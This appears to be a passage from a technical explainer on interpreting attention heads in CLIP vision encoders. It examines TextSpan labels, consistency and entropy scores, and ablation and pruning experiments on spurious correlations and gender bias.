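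Other lists have a theme with one exception. The list for L21.H7 includes a pin, a thimble, a bookmark and a pen, but its fourth description is "Picture taken in Rwanda". Four of the five descriptions for L22.H7 are about seasons, and the fifth is "Posed shot". Whether such a head counts as specialised depends on how many exceptions a label can have, which is why later papers tried to quantify specialisation.

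### Retrieving images with a single head

If a head tracks colour, it should make similar contributions for images with similar colours. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to search for images by one property at a time. They took the head's direct contribution $c(I)$ for a query image $I$, computed its dot product with the contribution $c(I')$ for every other image $I'$ in the dataset, and retrieved the images with the highest dot products.

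Different heads returned different results for the same query. For one query, the colour head returned pictures with black-and-white objects, while the counting head returned pictures with two objects. Both results fit the heads' labels, and the second is some evidence that the counting head responds to quantity as well as numerals.

The dot product doesn't measure quite the same thing that TextSpan describes. With each contribution split into its average $\bar{c}$ and a remainder $\delta$, as in the discussion of mean-ablation, the score is

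$$\langle c(I), c(I')\rangle = \langle c(I), \bar{c}\rangle + \langle \bar{c}, \delta(I')\rangle + \langle \delta(I), \delta(I')\rangle$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The second doesn't depend on the query, so it favours the same candidates in every search. Only the third compares the parts that vary between images, which are the parts TextSpan describes. Subtracting the average contribution from both images would leave only the third term.

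*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* presents CLIP-InterpreT, an interactive tool for this kind of search. The tool can combine all the heads that share a label and compare images by the cosine similarity of the combined contributions. Given a picture of a tiger and using the colour heads of a ViT-B/32, it retrieves four ImageNet pictures that share the tiger picture's orange, black and green. It can also search with one head at a time. For a picture of pandas in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, searching with L11.H7 (colours) returns images with similar colours, and searching with L10.H5 (animals) returns images of animals.

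All of these checks are qualitative, as Gandelsman and colleagues say of their own. The reader has to judge the matches from a few queries. This is a weak test because similar images tend to share many properties, so a head that recognised pandas would also retrieve black-and-white animals.

It is also easy to fit a label to the results after seeing them. In one CLIP-InterpreT example, the heads labelled "pattern" are given a picture of an animal lying on grass and return more pictures of animals lying on grass. The caption presents this as a success because the images share the "pattern" of an animal lying on grass. That is a looser meaning of "pattern" than stripes or checks, and almost any set of similar pictures would fit it.

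A quantitative version would need images in which colour, object and number vary independently. Someone could then measure how often a colour head's nearest neighbours match the query in colour, and compare that rate with the rates for random heads and the full CLIP vector. None of these papers reports such a measurement for single heads.

### The Concept Consistency Score

*Pruning the Paradox* replaces the reader's judgement of a list with a score from 0 to 5. The Concept Consistency Score, or CCS, takes three steps:

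1. TextSpan selects the top five descriptions for a head, $T_1$ to $T_5$.
2. ChatGPT names the concept they have in common, $C_h$, guided by five hand-labelled examples.
3. Three other language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) each judge whether a description fits the concept. It counts only if all three agree that it does.

The score is the number of descriptions that pass:

$$\mathrm{CCS}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}\left[T_i \text{ fits } C_h\right]$$

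The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The published top five descriptions for L20.H0 are of pictures taken in Hungary, New England and the English countryside, plus "Futuristic technological concept" and "Playful siblings". ChatGPT labelled the head "locations", which fits the first three descriptions but not the last two, in agreement with the published score of 3.

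The requirement for unanimity makes a score of 5 hard to reach. If each judge accepts a fitting description 95% of the time, and the judges make their mistakes independently, a head with five fitting descriptions will get the 15 correct judgements it needs only 46% of the time. Real judges probably make many of the same mistakes, so the true rate should be higher, but some coherent heads will still miss the top score.

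To check the judges, one of the paper's authors assessed 100 descriptions from three of the models. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.81 and 0.83. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If the author and the judges each accepted 70% of the descriptions, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean that they agreed on about 92%. The language models are therefore a reasonable substitute for the author, who is only one person and has a stake in the method. Both the author and the models judged whether a phrase fits a word, without looking at what the heads do with images.

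### How many heads score 5

The paper scored the heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models. It gives the results as fractions, which the table converts to numbers of heads. DataComp is another collection of image-text pairs.

| Model | Training data | Heads scored | Score 0–1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Share scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 48 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 8 | 16.7% |
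| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 48 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 22.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 48 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 20.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 48 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 27.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 64 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 25.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 64 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 19 | 21 | 32.8% |

*Pruning the Paradox* concludes that larger models, and models trained on larger and more diverse data, have more consistent heads. The effect of the data looks plausible, since the OpenAI version has the lowest share of consistent heads at every size. But some of the differences are tiny. For example, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has only two more consistent heads than its ViT-B/32.

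The effect of size is less convincing because the comparison covers different parts of the models. Four layers are a third of a Base model but only a sixth of ViT-L/14, and in the Base models most of the top scores come from the last two layers. In the last two layers of ViT-B/16, also a sixth of the model, 8 of 24 heads (33%) score 5 in both the OpenAI and the LAION version, according to the paper's lists. That is slightly more than in either version of ViT-L/14. ViT-B/32 still has a lower share, with five of 24 heads in one version and six in the other.

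In the LAION-trained ViT-L/14, the next-to-last layer, layer 22, is the most consistent. It has nine of the 21 heads that score 5, compared with five each in layers 21 and 23 and two in layer 20. The most common label is location, which applies to ten heads that score 3 or 5. Many heads may specialise in places, but the count could also be high because the pool contains many place names.

### A broad enough label fits anything

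L21.H5 has a perfect score, even though its five sentences describe different things: a facial expression, typographic artwork, a big object, a landscape and a burst of motion. ChatGPT labelled the head "descriptive". Every sentence in the pool is a description, so all three judges agreed that the label fit all five.

Three more of this model's 21 heads with a score of 5 have labels of this kind. L23.H9 is also "descriptive", L20.H14 is "descriptions" and L22.H5 is "visual". Without these four, the share of heads with a perfect score falls from 32.8% to 26.6%. Across all six models, 13 of the 79 top-scoring heads have one of these three labels.

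Several heads with an obvious theme miss the top score. The counting head L23.H10, the scene head L22.H2 and the colour head L22.H11 don't appear in the lists of heads that score 5, 3, 1 or 0, so each must have scored 2 or 4. By this measure, L21.H5 is more consistent than the head Gandelsman and colleagues chose as their example of a colour head.

The opposite can happen when ChatGPT picks a narrow label. It labelled L21.H6 "professions", apparently because of a phrase about an animal trainer. The other four phrases are about Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, street fashion and a leg, so the head scored no more than 1. With the label "descriptive", the same five phrases could have scored 5. A high CCS is therefore only informative alongside the label, because a 5 for "descriptive" reveals nothing about the list, unlike a 5 for "letters".

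### Two earlier scores

CCS developed from two scores in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, a 2024 paper by some of the same researchers on the same six models.

The entanglement score measures how often heads in a model share a label. It was 0.343 and 0.359 for the two versions of ViT-L/14 and between 0.437 and 0.541 for the four Base models. The paper takes the lower scores as a sign that larger models are easier to interpret, because each property belongs to fewer heads. But the score depends heavily on how the labels are worded. Heads labelled "locations" and "settings" count as different even if they do the same thing, and a shared "colours" label can hide the difference between a head that tracks hue and one that separates black-and-white photographs from the rest.

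The association score is the share of heads for which at least three of the five descriptions fit the label. This equals the share of heads with a CCS of 3, 4 or 5, so the two papers can be compared directly. The results differ widely. For the LAION-trained ViT-B/16, 16.6% of heads met this threshold in 2024 and 77.1% in 2025. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored higher than its ViT-B/16 in 2024 (45.3% against 35.4%) but lower in 2025 (65.6% against 79.2%).

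In 2024 the researchers judged the descriptions by hand, while in 2025 three language models had to agree, which should have made passing harder. ChatGPT named the concepts in both papers, but it may have chosen broader names in 2025. Broader names seem a likelier explanation than lenient judges, because the judges agreed closely with a human on the 2025 labels. Either way, a result like "three quarters of the heads are consistent" depends on the particular set of labels as much as on the model.

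### Concept Entropy

*DeAR* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts CLIP to new classification tasks, treating specialised heads differently from the rest. To identify the specialised heads, it measures how each head's descriptions are distributed over a fixed set of concepts, without first naming the head.

Ma and colleagues first ran TextSpan on the last four layers of a ViT-B/16. They then converted every selected phrase into a vector using SBERT, a language model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm that doesn't need a preset number of groups sorted these vectors into 12 groups: location, object, colour, shape, texture, animal, human, text, number, style, emotion and action. They chose the first five as their core attributes.

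Each of a head's top $N$ phrases goes to the concept $c_j$ whose centre is closest. The share of phrases that end up with concept $c_j$ is $P(c_j)$, and the Concept Entropy of the head is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(c_j)\,\log_2 P(c_j)$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts. This is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the phrases belong to one concept, it is zero.

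Suppose a head has ten phrases, with nine about colour and one about texture. Then

$$H = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

If the ten phrases are instead spread evenly over five concepts, with two for each, then

$$H = -5 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2 = \log_2 5 \approx 2.32 \text{ bits}$$

The first head counts as specialised and the second as a generalist. With all 12 concepts, the maximum would be 3.58 bits.

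This avoids the problem of labels broad enough to fit every phrase. The five phrases for L21.H5 could plausibly each fall into a different category (emotion, text, object, location and action). The head's entropy would then be 2.32 bits, the maximum for five phrases, even though its CCS is a perfect 5.

Concept Entropy has a similar weakness in its choice of concepts. If only the five core attributes are available, the method must assign every phrase to one of them. The phrases for a head that specialises in letters resemble each other, so it might assign them all to shape. The head would then have an entropy of zero and look like a perfect shape specialist. However, *Supplementary Material for DeAR* (2026) lists some heads under text, number and animal, so the final roles must draw on more than the five attributes.

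### Do the published roles follow from the entropy?

*Supplementary Material for DeAR* classifies the 20% of heads with the lowest entropy as specialised, the 20% with the highest as generalist, and the 60% in between as mixed. For 48 heads, that would be about ten specialised, ten generalist and 28 mixed.

By contrast, the table of roles in the same document assigns a specific concept to 36 heads, describes seven as generalists and leaves only five as mixed. The 36 specialised heads can't all have come from the lowest fifth, so the researchers may have adjusted the roles after reading the phrases, or used another rule for part of the table.

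Some labels also rest on mixed lists of phrases. For L11.H5, a shape head, the main paper shows six phrases, including a regular octagon, a rectangular object and a scalene triangle. For the same head, the supplement lists three animals (a reptile, a seagull and a snail), a scalene triangle and a herringbone pattern. Another shape head, L9.H10, has a list that includes an octagon, an owl and a time travel device. The main paper uses L8.H0 as its example of a generalist, but the supplement lists it as a location head.

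### Two sets of labels for one model

Both *Pruning the Paradox* and *Supplementary Material for DeAR* label the late heads of a ViT-B/16, so their labels can be compared head by head. The DeAR papers number layers from one, so their layer 12 is layer 11 here. Matching the layer numbers directly would pair the colour head L11.H10 with a location head one layer earlier.

The comparison makes sense only if both used the same weights, and the DeAR papers are unclear about this. Ma and colleagues write that they used OpenCLIP, but the supplement refers to the "official pre-trained CLIP model", which suggests OpenAI's weights. The OpenCLIP software can load OpenAI's weights as well as OpenCLIP's own.

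The labels in the DeAR supplement appear to come from the LAION weights. *Pruning the Paradox* publishes labels for 31 heads of the LAION-trained ViT-B/16, and 11 of them have the same or an equivalent label in DeAR. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, only three of 28 labels match, and all three are location, the most common label in DeAR. The phrases also agree. For L11.H11, both papers list the letters J and K, "A swirling eddy" and the letter C, in that order, which would be unlikely if the two models had different weights.

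The next table compares some of the labels for the LAION weights.

| Head | Label in 2025 | CCS | Label in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L11.H0 | Locations | 5 | Location |
| L11.H7 | Objects | 5 | Object |
| L11.H10 | Colours | 5 | Colour |
| L11.H9 | Numbers | 3 | Number |
| L11.H11 | Letters | 3 | Text |
| L9.H2 | Textures | 0 or 1 | Texture |
| L11.H8 | Objects | 5 | Mixed |
| L9.H3 | Descriptive | 5 | Location |
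| L8.H4 | Variety | 0 or 1 | Emotion |

In the first five rows, the papers agree on the concept, though for two of those heads only three of the five descriptions fit. Both papers call L9.H2 a texture head, and both lists include a furry animal and a close-up of synthetic fabric, but one paper gives it almost the lowest possible score while the other classes it as a core attribute head.

ChatGPT seems to have missed a theme in each of the last two rows. DeAR's phrases for L9.H3 describe a sunlit meadow path, an abandoned building and a city alley, which are all places. Its phrases for L8.H4 describe a sarcastic raised eyebrow, an intrigued facial expression and a young person. "Emotion" fits that list better than "variety".

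Three sources label head L11.H3 differently. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* presents it as an environment and weather head, with heatmaps that highlight flowers, a tornado and the sun. *Pruning the Paradox* labels it "settings", with a score of 3. The DeAR supplement classes it as mixed, with phrases about wild animals, a chef and cars.

### Why agreement doesn't make a label correct

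The matching labels show that TextSpan is reproducible, but the algorithm has no random steps, so the same weights, images and sentences should always produce the same list. All of these papers also seem to use much the same pool of sentences. The garbled "Intrica wood carvingte" appears in both the original lists and those of *Pruning the Paradox*, and many of the DeAR phrases are in the original lists too.

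A second team using the same method and pool will therefore repeat any mistake that comes from either. In the earlier toy example without "red" in the pool, the second team would get the same misleading label, "square". A label would be better supported if it also came from a pool written by someone else, or from a method that doesn't use sentences.

Neither CCS nor Concept Entropy can detect this kind of mistake, because both take only TextSpan's descriptions as input. Two heads with the same five descriptions get the same score, even if the descriptions explain 40% of the variance in one head and 5% in the other. Both scores also weight every description equally, although the first usually explains more of the variance than the fifth.

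"Consistent" in these papers means that the sentences on a head's list are about the same thing. It doesn't mean that the head behaves consistently across images, or that the model relies on it for the property in its label. *Pruning the Paradox* tests this reliance separately, by pruning heads according to their scores.

One experiment in DeAR does depend on the heads themselves. The method adds five learnable tokens to the model, one for each core attribute, and uses the roles to control which heads can pass information between these tokens and the image. A head labelled "colour", for instance, can take in information from the colour token but not from the other four. Generalist heads are cut off from all five. On ImageNet, *Supplementary Material for DeAR* reports a score of 74.73, which combines accuracy on classes seen in training with accuracy on new ones. Shuffling the roles at random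 among the heads lowered the score to 70.85. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.2 points, so the roles carry some information about how the heads work.

This supports the grouping of the heads more than the names of the groups. The five tokens are free parameters, and nothing connects the colour token to colour except its link to the heads with that label. Swapping the words "colour" and "texture" throughout the method would produce the same trained model. Shuffling also changes which heads are cut off from the new tokens, so part of the drop may be unrelated to the attributes.

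## Does removing a labelled head change what its label predicts?

TextSpan's lists describe a head's output. Researchers test whether CLIP's answers depend on that output by removing the head and checking how well CLIP does on tasks that involve the property in the head's label.

If some heads are labelled "location", removing them should make the model worse at recognising which country a photograph comes from. It should do much less harm on tasks where location hardly matters, such as telling a truck from a frog. Otherwise the heads may be important for every task. Removing them should also hurt the location task more than removing the same number of random heads, because losing any group of heads might lower accuracy. The random heads should come from the same layers as the labelled ones, since CLIP's last few layers contribute far more to the prediction than the others.

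On some tasks, location information causes the model to make errors, so removing location heads should raise accuracy. The first causal test of TextSpan's labels was based on a prediction of this kind.

### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset consists of pictures of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In half of the 5,794 test pictures, the background does not match the type of bird. CLIP often relies on the background, so it tends to classify a landbird over water as a waterbird.

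The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups of pictures formed by combining bird and background. A model that used only the background would get half of all the pictures right, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists, marked every head that seemed to encode a geographical location or a kind of place, and mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions. A location head may add to the "waterbird" score when it detects water, but after mean-ablation it contributes the same amount to the score for every image. The table shows accuracy, in percent, before and after ablation.

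| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| Worst group | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Worst group, best of five random ablations | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |

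Worst-group accuracy alone can be misleading. In ViT-L/14 the worst group is landbirds on water, so an ablation that only made the model predict "landbird" more often would raise worst-group accuracy. It would also lower accuracy for waterbirds on land, but in the actual ablation that accuracy rose by 11.6 points.

A more direct measure of the background's influence is the difference in a model's accuracy on the same kind of bird between its usual background and the wrong one. As the label "location" predicts, this difference shrank in all three models for both kinds of bird. In ViT-L/14 it fell from 26.9 to 14.3 points for waterbirds and from 47.1 to 22.0 for landbirds. In ViT-B/16 it disappeared for waterbirds.

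The losses mostly fit the label too. As expected, all three models got worse at recognising waterbirds on water, by 1.0 to 7.5 points, because the water had been helping them.

Overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.2% in ViT-L/14 and from 77.0% to 84.1% in ViT-H/14. The paper also reports a rise from 76.7% to 83.8% in ViT-B/16, but the 76.7% is inconsistent with the accuracies it reports for the four groups. Each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water in the standard test set, so the four accuracies before ablation imply an overall accuracy of at most 74.8%.

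It is also unclear which intervention was used. The paper's text describes mean-ablation, but the caption for the overall accuracies says that the heads' direct effects were zeroed. The difference could matter because there are only two possible answers, and zeroing a head also removes any constant bias it adds towards one of them.

### How many heads, and compared with what?

Gandelsman and colleagues don't say how many location heads they removed, but their lists for ViT-L/14 allow a rough estimate. At least ten of the 64 late heads have four or more descriptions of places among their top five, and at least 16 have three or more. The number removed therefore depends a good deal on how strictly the researchers read the lists.

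The random control always removed ten heads, which is probably not the number removed in the real ablation, and the paper doesn't mention matching the heads by layer. If the random heads were drawn from all 384 in ViT-L/14, on average fewer than two of the ten would be in the last four layers. The direct contributions of heads in earlier layers hardly affect the answer, so this control would be too easy to beat.

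The control is otherwise strict, because Gandelsman and colleagues report the best of five random sets, and a random set can include location heads by chance. The labelled heads still did better by 15.2 points in ViT-L/14, 5.2 in ViT-B/16 and 6.3 in ViT-H/14.

But removing one random set of heads raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 by ten points, 40% of the gain from removing the labelled heads. So a rise in worst-group accuracy isn't enough to show that the removed heads encode location.

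### Other versions of the test

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, repeated the experiment with TextSpan labels on OpenCLIP models of the same three sizes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 62.3% in ViT-B/16, from 44.5% to 61.8% in ViT-L/14 and from 50.3% to 58.7% in ViT-H/14. All three improved, but compared with the original experiment, ViT-L/14 gained 17 points instead of 25 and ViT-H/14 started 13 points higher. Different captions or a different choice of heads could explain these differences. Yeo and colleagues point out that two people may well disagree about which lists describe a background.

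Choosing the heads automatically also works. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* scored each model's components and mean-ablated the ten most associated with "location" but not with "bird", which raised worst-group accuracy in every model. The researchers had first rebuilt the dataset because some of the original background photographs already contained birds.

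None of these results shows that the model got worse at recognising locations. Yeo and colleagues tested this by asking CLIP to name the background instead of the bird, and compared two groups of heads that they had found without TextSpan. The first group contributed most when CLIP named the background correctly. The second contributed more to CLIP's wrong answers about birds on mismatched backgrounds than to its right ones.

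Ablating the first group impaired background recognition much more than ablating the second. Ablating the second group also reduced accuracy only slightly when CLIP had to name both the bird and the background. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the second group encodes the association between birds and their backgrounds rather than the background itself. If this hypothesis is right, a head can cause errors on Waterbirds without being a location head. Better performance on Waterbirds after ablating a head would then be weak support for a location label unless background recognition also got worse.

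They also tested whether the ablation lowers accuracy on other tasks. CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals in common and uncommon habitats, such as polar bears on snow and on grass, and the model has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. After they ablated the heads with background labels, accuracy on the uncommon habitats fell from 54.8% to 52.6% in ViT-B/16, from 66.1% to 62.5% in ViT-L/14 and from 72.7% to 71.4% in ViT-H/14. So these heads also help the model classify animals when the habitat is misleading.

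The paper also reports a wider gap between common and uncommon habitats after the ablation, but the increase seems to come from how the researchers calculated it. For ViT-L/14, accuracy on uncommon habitats plus the gap comes to 81.9 both before the ablation (66.1 + 15.8) and after it (62.5 + 19.4). The other two models show the same pattern. The researchers seem to have subtracted the ablated model's accuracy on uncommon habitats from the intact model's accuracy on common ones. If so, the wider gap doesn't show whether the ablated model relies less on habitat, and it doesn't count against the label.

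Background information can also be removed without changing any heads. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits the final image vectors of a ViT-B/32 into 50 concepts and removes those related to the background, which improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. The gains from head ablation therefore show that the labels helped people find background information, but not that this information is confined to a few heads.

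### Pruning by Concept Consistency Score

In *Quantifying Interpretability in CLIP Models with Concept Consistency*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) tested whether heads with consistent descriptions matter more than others. The paper gives the same scores for the same six models as *Pruning the Paradox* and appears to be another version of that study, although it describes GPT-4o as the only judge.

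Pruning set the heads' attention weights to zero in the running model, which, unlike the Waterbirds ablation, also removed their indirect effects. Those effects may be one reason why some of the background's influence remained after the Waterbirds ablation. But pruning also removes the heads' average output and can disturb later layers, so part of the damage may be unrelated to the property in the label.

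Madasu and colleagues pruned all the heads that score 5 and, separately, all those that score 0 or 1. The table shows how many percentage points of zero-shot accuracy each model lost, listing the loss from pruning the high-scoring heads first. Food-101 contains pictures of dishes, and Country-211 contains photographs from 211 countries.

| Model | Heads pruned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | Country-211 |
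|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 8 / 4 | 4.4 / 2.1 | 9.0 / 2.7 | 10.6 / 1.9 | 5.7 / 0.9 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 11 / 8 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.2 | 3.5 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 10 / 4 | 14.2 / 1.7 | 16.5 / 2.8 | 12.4 / 1.4 | 12.1 / 1.0 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 13 / 6 | 3.9 / 7.4 | 11.4 / 4.4 | 19.1 / 5.2 | 13.0 / 3.6 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 16 / 11 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 2.6 / 0.7 | 2.3 / 0.3 | 8.7 / 1.3 |
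| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 21 / 3 | 1.8 / 0.1 | 3.3 / 0.1 | 4.6 / 0.7 | 10.0 / 0.8 |

According to the paper, pruning high-scoring heads consistently does much more damage than pruning low-scoring ones on every dataset. This is true for CIFAR-100 and Food-101, although the difference is small for the DataComp model on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it is false for half of the models. Pruning the low-scoring heads reduced accuracy slightly more in the DataComp model and in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and nearly twice as much in the LAION-trained ViT-B/16. On Country-211, the DataComp model's accuracy fell equally little either way, but it was only 4.4% to begin with.

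The results on Oxford-Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, don't fit the claim either. Both versions of ViT-L/14 became slightly more accurate when either group of heads was removed. The LAION-trained ViT-B/16 lost 17.3 points without its 13 high-scoring heads and 16.0 points without its six low-scoring ones.

The groups also differ in size, most of all in the LAION-trained ViT-L/14, where one has 21 heads and the other has three. On Food-101, this model loses about 0.22 points per pruned head in both groups. Dividing by the number of heads isn't a proper correction, since the effects of single heads aren't additive, but it shows that the raw difference means little here.

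Comparing against random heads is more informative. Madasu and colleagues pruned as many random heads as high-scoring ones and averaged the results over three runs. They report that pruning the high-scoring heads lowered accuracy substantially more than pruning random ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101, and that the difference was smaller in larger models. This is reasonable evidence that consistent heads tend to be more important.

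Depth may account for some of the difference, though, because the paper doesn't say whether the random heads came from the same layers. In the LAION-trained ViT-B/16, six of the 13 high-scoring heads are in the last layer, while none of the six low-scoring heads are. Heads in the last layer may matter more regardless of their descriptions.

Madasu and colleagues also found that pruning the high-scoring heads of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 cut accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, from 49.9% to 25.5%. They conclude that the score identifies heads that encode general concepts and avoid spurious correlations. The claim about spurious correlations doesn't follow. Nine of the 16 high-scoring heads in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 have the label "locations", and Gandelsman and colleagues made CLIP rely less on a spurious correlation by ablating location heads.

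### Pruning the heads for one concept

Even a perfect result for the consistency score would not show that colour heads matter for colour. To test whether heads matter for their labelled concept, Madasu and colleagues pruned only the high-scoring heads for one concept at a time and ran the model on tasks that did or didn't involve that concept.

In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, pruning the location heads lowered accuracy on Country-211 from 22.81% to 14.09%. Pruning heads for an unrelated concept, such as animals, had little effect.

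This result is more impressive than the paper makes it sound. In the paper's list for this model, L11.H6 is the only head with a score of 5 and the label "locations". If the researchers pruned exactly the listed heads, removing one head out of 144 caused a loss of 8.7 points. Pruning all ten high-scoring heads caused a loss of 12.1 points. The list also has only one animal head, L11.H11, so the control would also be a single head in the same layer.

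The control also helps to rule out the possibility that performance fell on Country-211 only because it is a hard task, where almost any damage to the model might show up first. If that were the reason, pruning the animal head should have hurt performance there too.

The comparison also needs a measure of how much pruning L11.H6 in the same model harms tasks that don't involve location. Pruning each of the other last-layer heads in turn would help too, because one animal head is a small sample. Zeroing L11.H6 removes its average output, so some of the loss could come from a changed balance between countries. Mean-ablating the head would show how much of the loss comes from this.

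The paper reports object recognition results for two other OpenAI models. In ViT-B/32, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.02% without the object heads, to 87.02% without the location heads and to 87.22% without the colour heads. The drops seem to follow the expected order, but they also follow group size, as the list has three object heads, two location heads and one colour head.

ViT-L/14 provides better evidence. Pruning its object heads lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 91.25%, while pruning location or colour heads had a negligible effect. The list for this model has only two object heads but nine location heads, so pruning the smaller group lowered accuracy more, though still by less than one point.

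The figure for these tests is labelled CIFAR-10, but the starting accuracies don't match the paper's main results for CIFAR-10. The unpruned ViT-B/32 has an accuracy of 87.6% in these tests and 75.68% in the main results, and the unpruned ViT-L/14 has 92.1% and 86.94%. The starting accuracy for Country-211 is the same in both places. The figure's title adds "(Objects)", so perhaps the researchers used only some of the CIFAR-10 classes, but they don't explain the difference.

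### Gender and occupation

Some heads have descriptions that suggest gender. The first two for L21.H2 in ViT-L/14 are "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". If CLIP uses such heads to predict people's occupations, removing them should make its predictions depend less on gender.

Yeo and colleagues tested this on GenderBias-VL, a collection of artificial pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. For each occupation, the model ranks the pictures by how well they match its name, and a measure called MaxSkew shows how unevenly the top $k$ represent the genders:

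$$\mathrm{MaxSkew@}k = \max_{g \in G}\; \log \frac{r_{g,k}}{1/|G|}$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups and $r_{g,k}$ is the share of the top $k$ pictures that show group $g$. If seven of the top ten show men, the value is log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34. Five men and five women give 0, and ten people of the same gender give 0.69. The results below are multiplied by 100.

The second dataset, FairFace, consists of photographs of faces. The model ranks them for the caption "A photo of an evil person" and for versions with other adjectives, including "smart" and "criminal". Yeo and colleagues reused the heads they had chosen for GenderBias-VL. The table shows MaxSkew before and after mean-ablating the heads with gender labels.

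| Test | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenderBias-VL, all test occupations (top 10) | 29.9 → 23.3 | 27.1 → 25.4 | 28.3 → 26.1 |
| GenderBias-VL, ten most biased occupations (top 10) | 38.2 → 29.4 | 40.5 → 34.3 | 36.1 → 33.4 |
| FairFace (top 1,000) | 31.3 → 16.8 | 30.1 → 26.2 | 13.3 → 13.9 |

On FairFace, skew fell by almost half in ViT-B/16 but rose slightly in ViT-H/14. Yeo and colleagues also chose heads with their own method, which uses no descriptions. Ablating those heads gave identical FairFace results in the two smaller models, 16.8 and 26.2, so the two methods probably picked the same heads. This supports the gender labels, because their method can't make errors that come from TextSpan's pool of sentences.

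Skew can fall without the model losing a stereotype. A model that couldn't recognise a lawyer would rank the pictures more or less at random, which would make its results more balanced. Its skew would still be above zero, because ten random pictures rarely show exactly five men and five women. If the pool is large and evenly split, random ranking gives an average MaxSkew of about 21 for the top ten. The ablated models score between 23.3 and 26.1 on all test occupations, so they moved towards the value for random ranking.

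To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to check whether the top ten pictures still show the right occupation. This check is impossible with FairFace, because there is no correct answer to which faces are evil.

The ten most biased occupations are also a problematic sample, because Yeo and colleagues chose them for having the largest accuracy differences between men and women in the intact model, and extreme values tend to shrink after almost any change. In ViT-B/16, ablating the heads with gender labels reduced the accuracy difference for these occupations from 74.0 points to 42.2. A control that ablated some random heads and amplified occupation-related features in others reduced it to 30.5. The amplification may explain part of that drop, so the control isn't clean, but it shows that this measure can fall a lot without finding the gender heads.

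*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* measures accuracy as well as bias, and draws its random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. The study uses 25,416 photographs from the FACET collection, showing people in 42 occupations. The intact ViT-L/14 misclassified 78.2% of the female doctors and 39.4% of the male doctors as nurses.

For each occupation, the researchers measured how strongly the model's answers depend on gender with Cramér's V:

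$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}}$$

$N$ is the number of photographs, $G$ the number of gender groups and $K$ the number of predicted occupations. The $\chi^2$ statistic grows as the predictions differ more between the groups. $V$ is 0 if gender makes no difference to the predictions and 1 if the association is complete.

Mean-ablating four heads in the last layers lowered $V$ from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy by 0.42 points. The corrected predictions shifted towards the right occupation. Merely weakening the model would not cause this, so it is better evidence than a drop in MaxSkew that the ablation removed a stereotype. However, the effect is small, and 95% of the measured association remained.

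The researchers report that random heads from the same layers did not have this effect, but the comparison favours the chosen heads. They tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds for selecting heads and kept the pair that lowered $V$ most without lowering accuracy, whereas the control was the average of ten random draws. A similar search among random sets would probably also find some that lower $V$. Choosing the heads on half of the photographs and testing them on the other half would avoid this problem.

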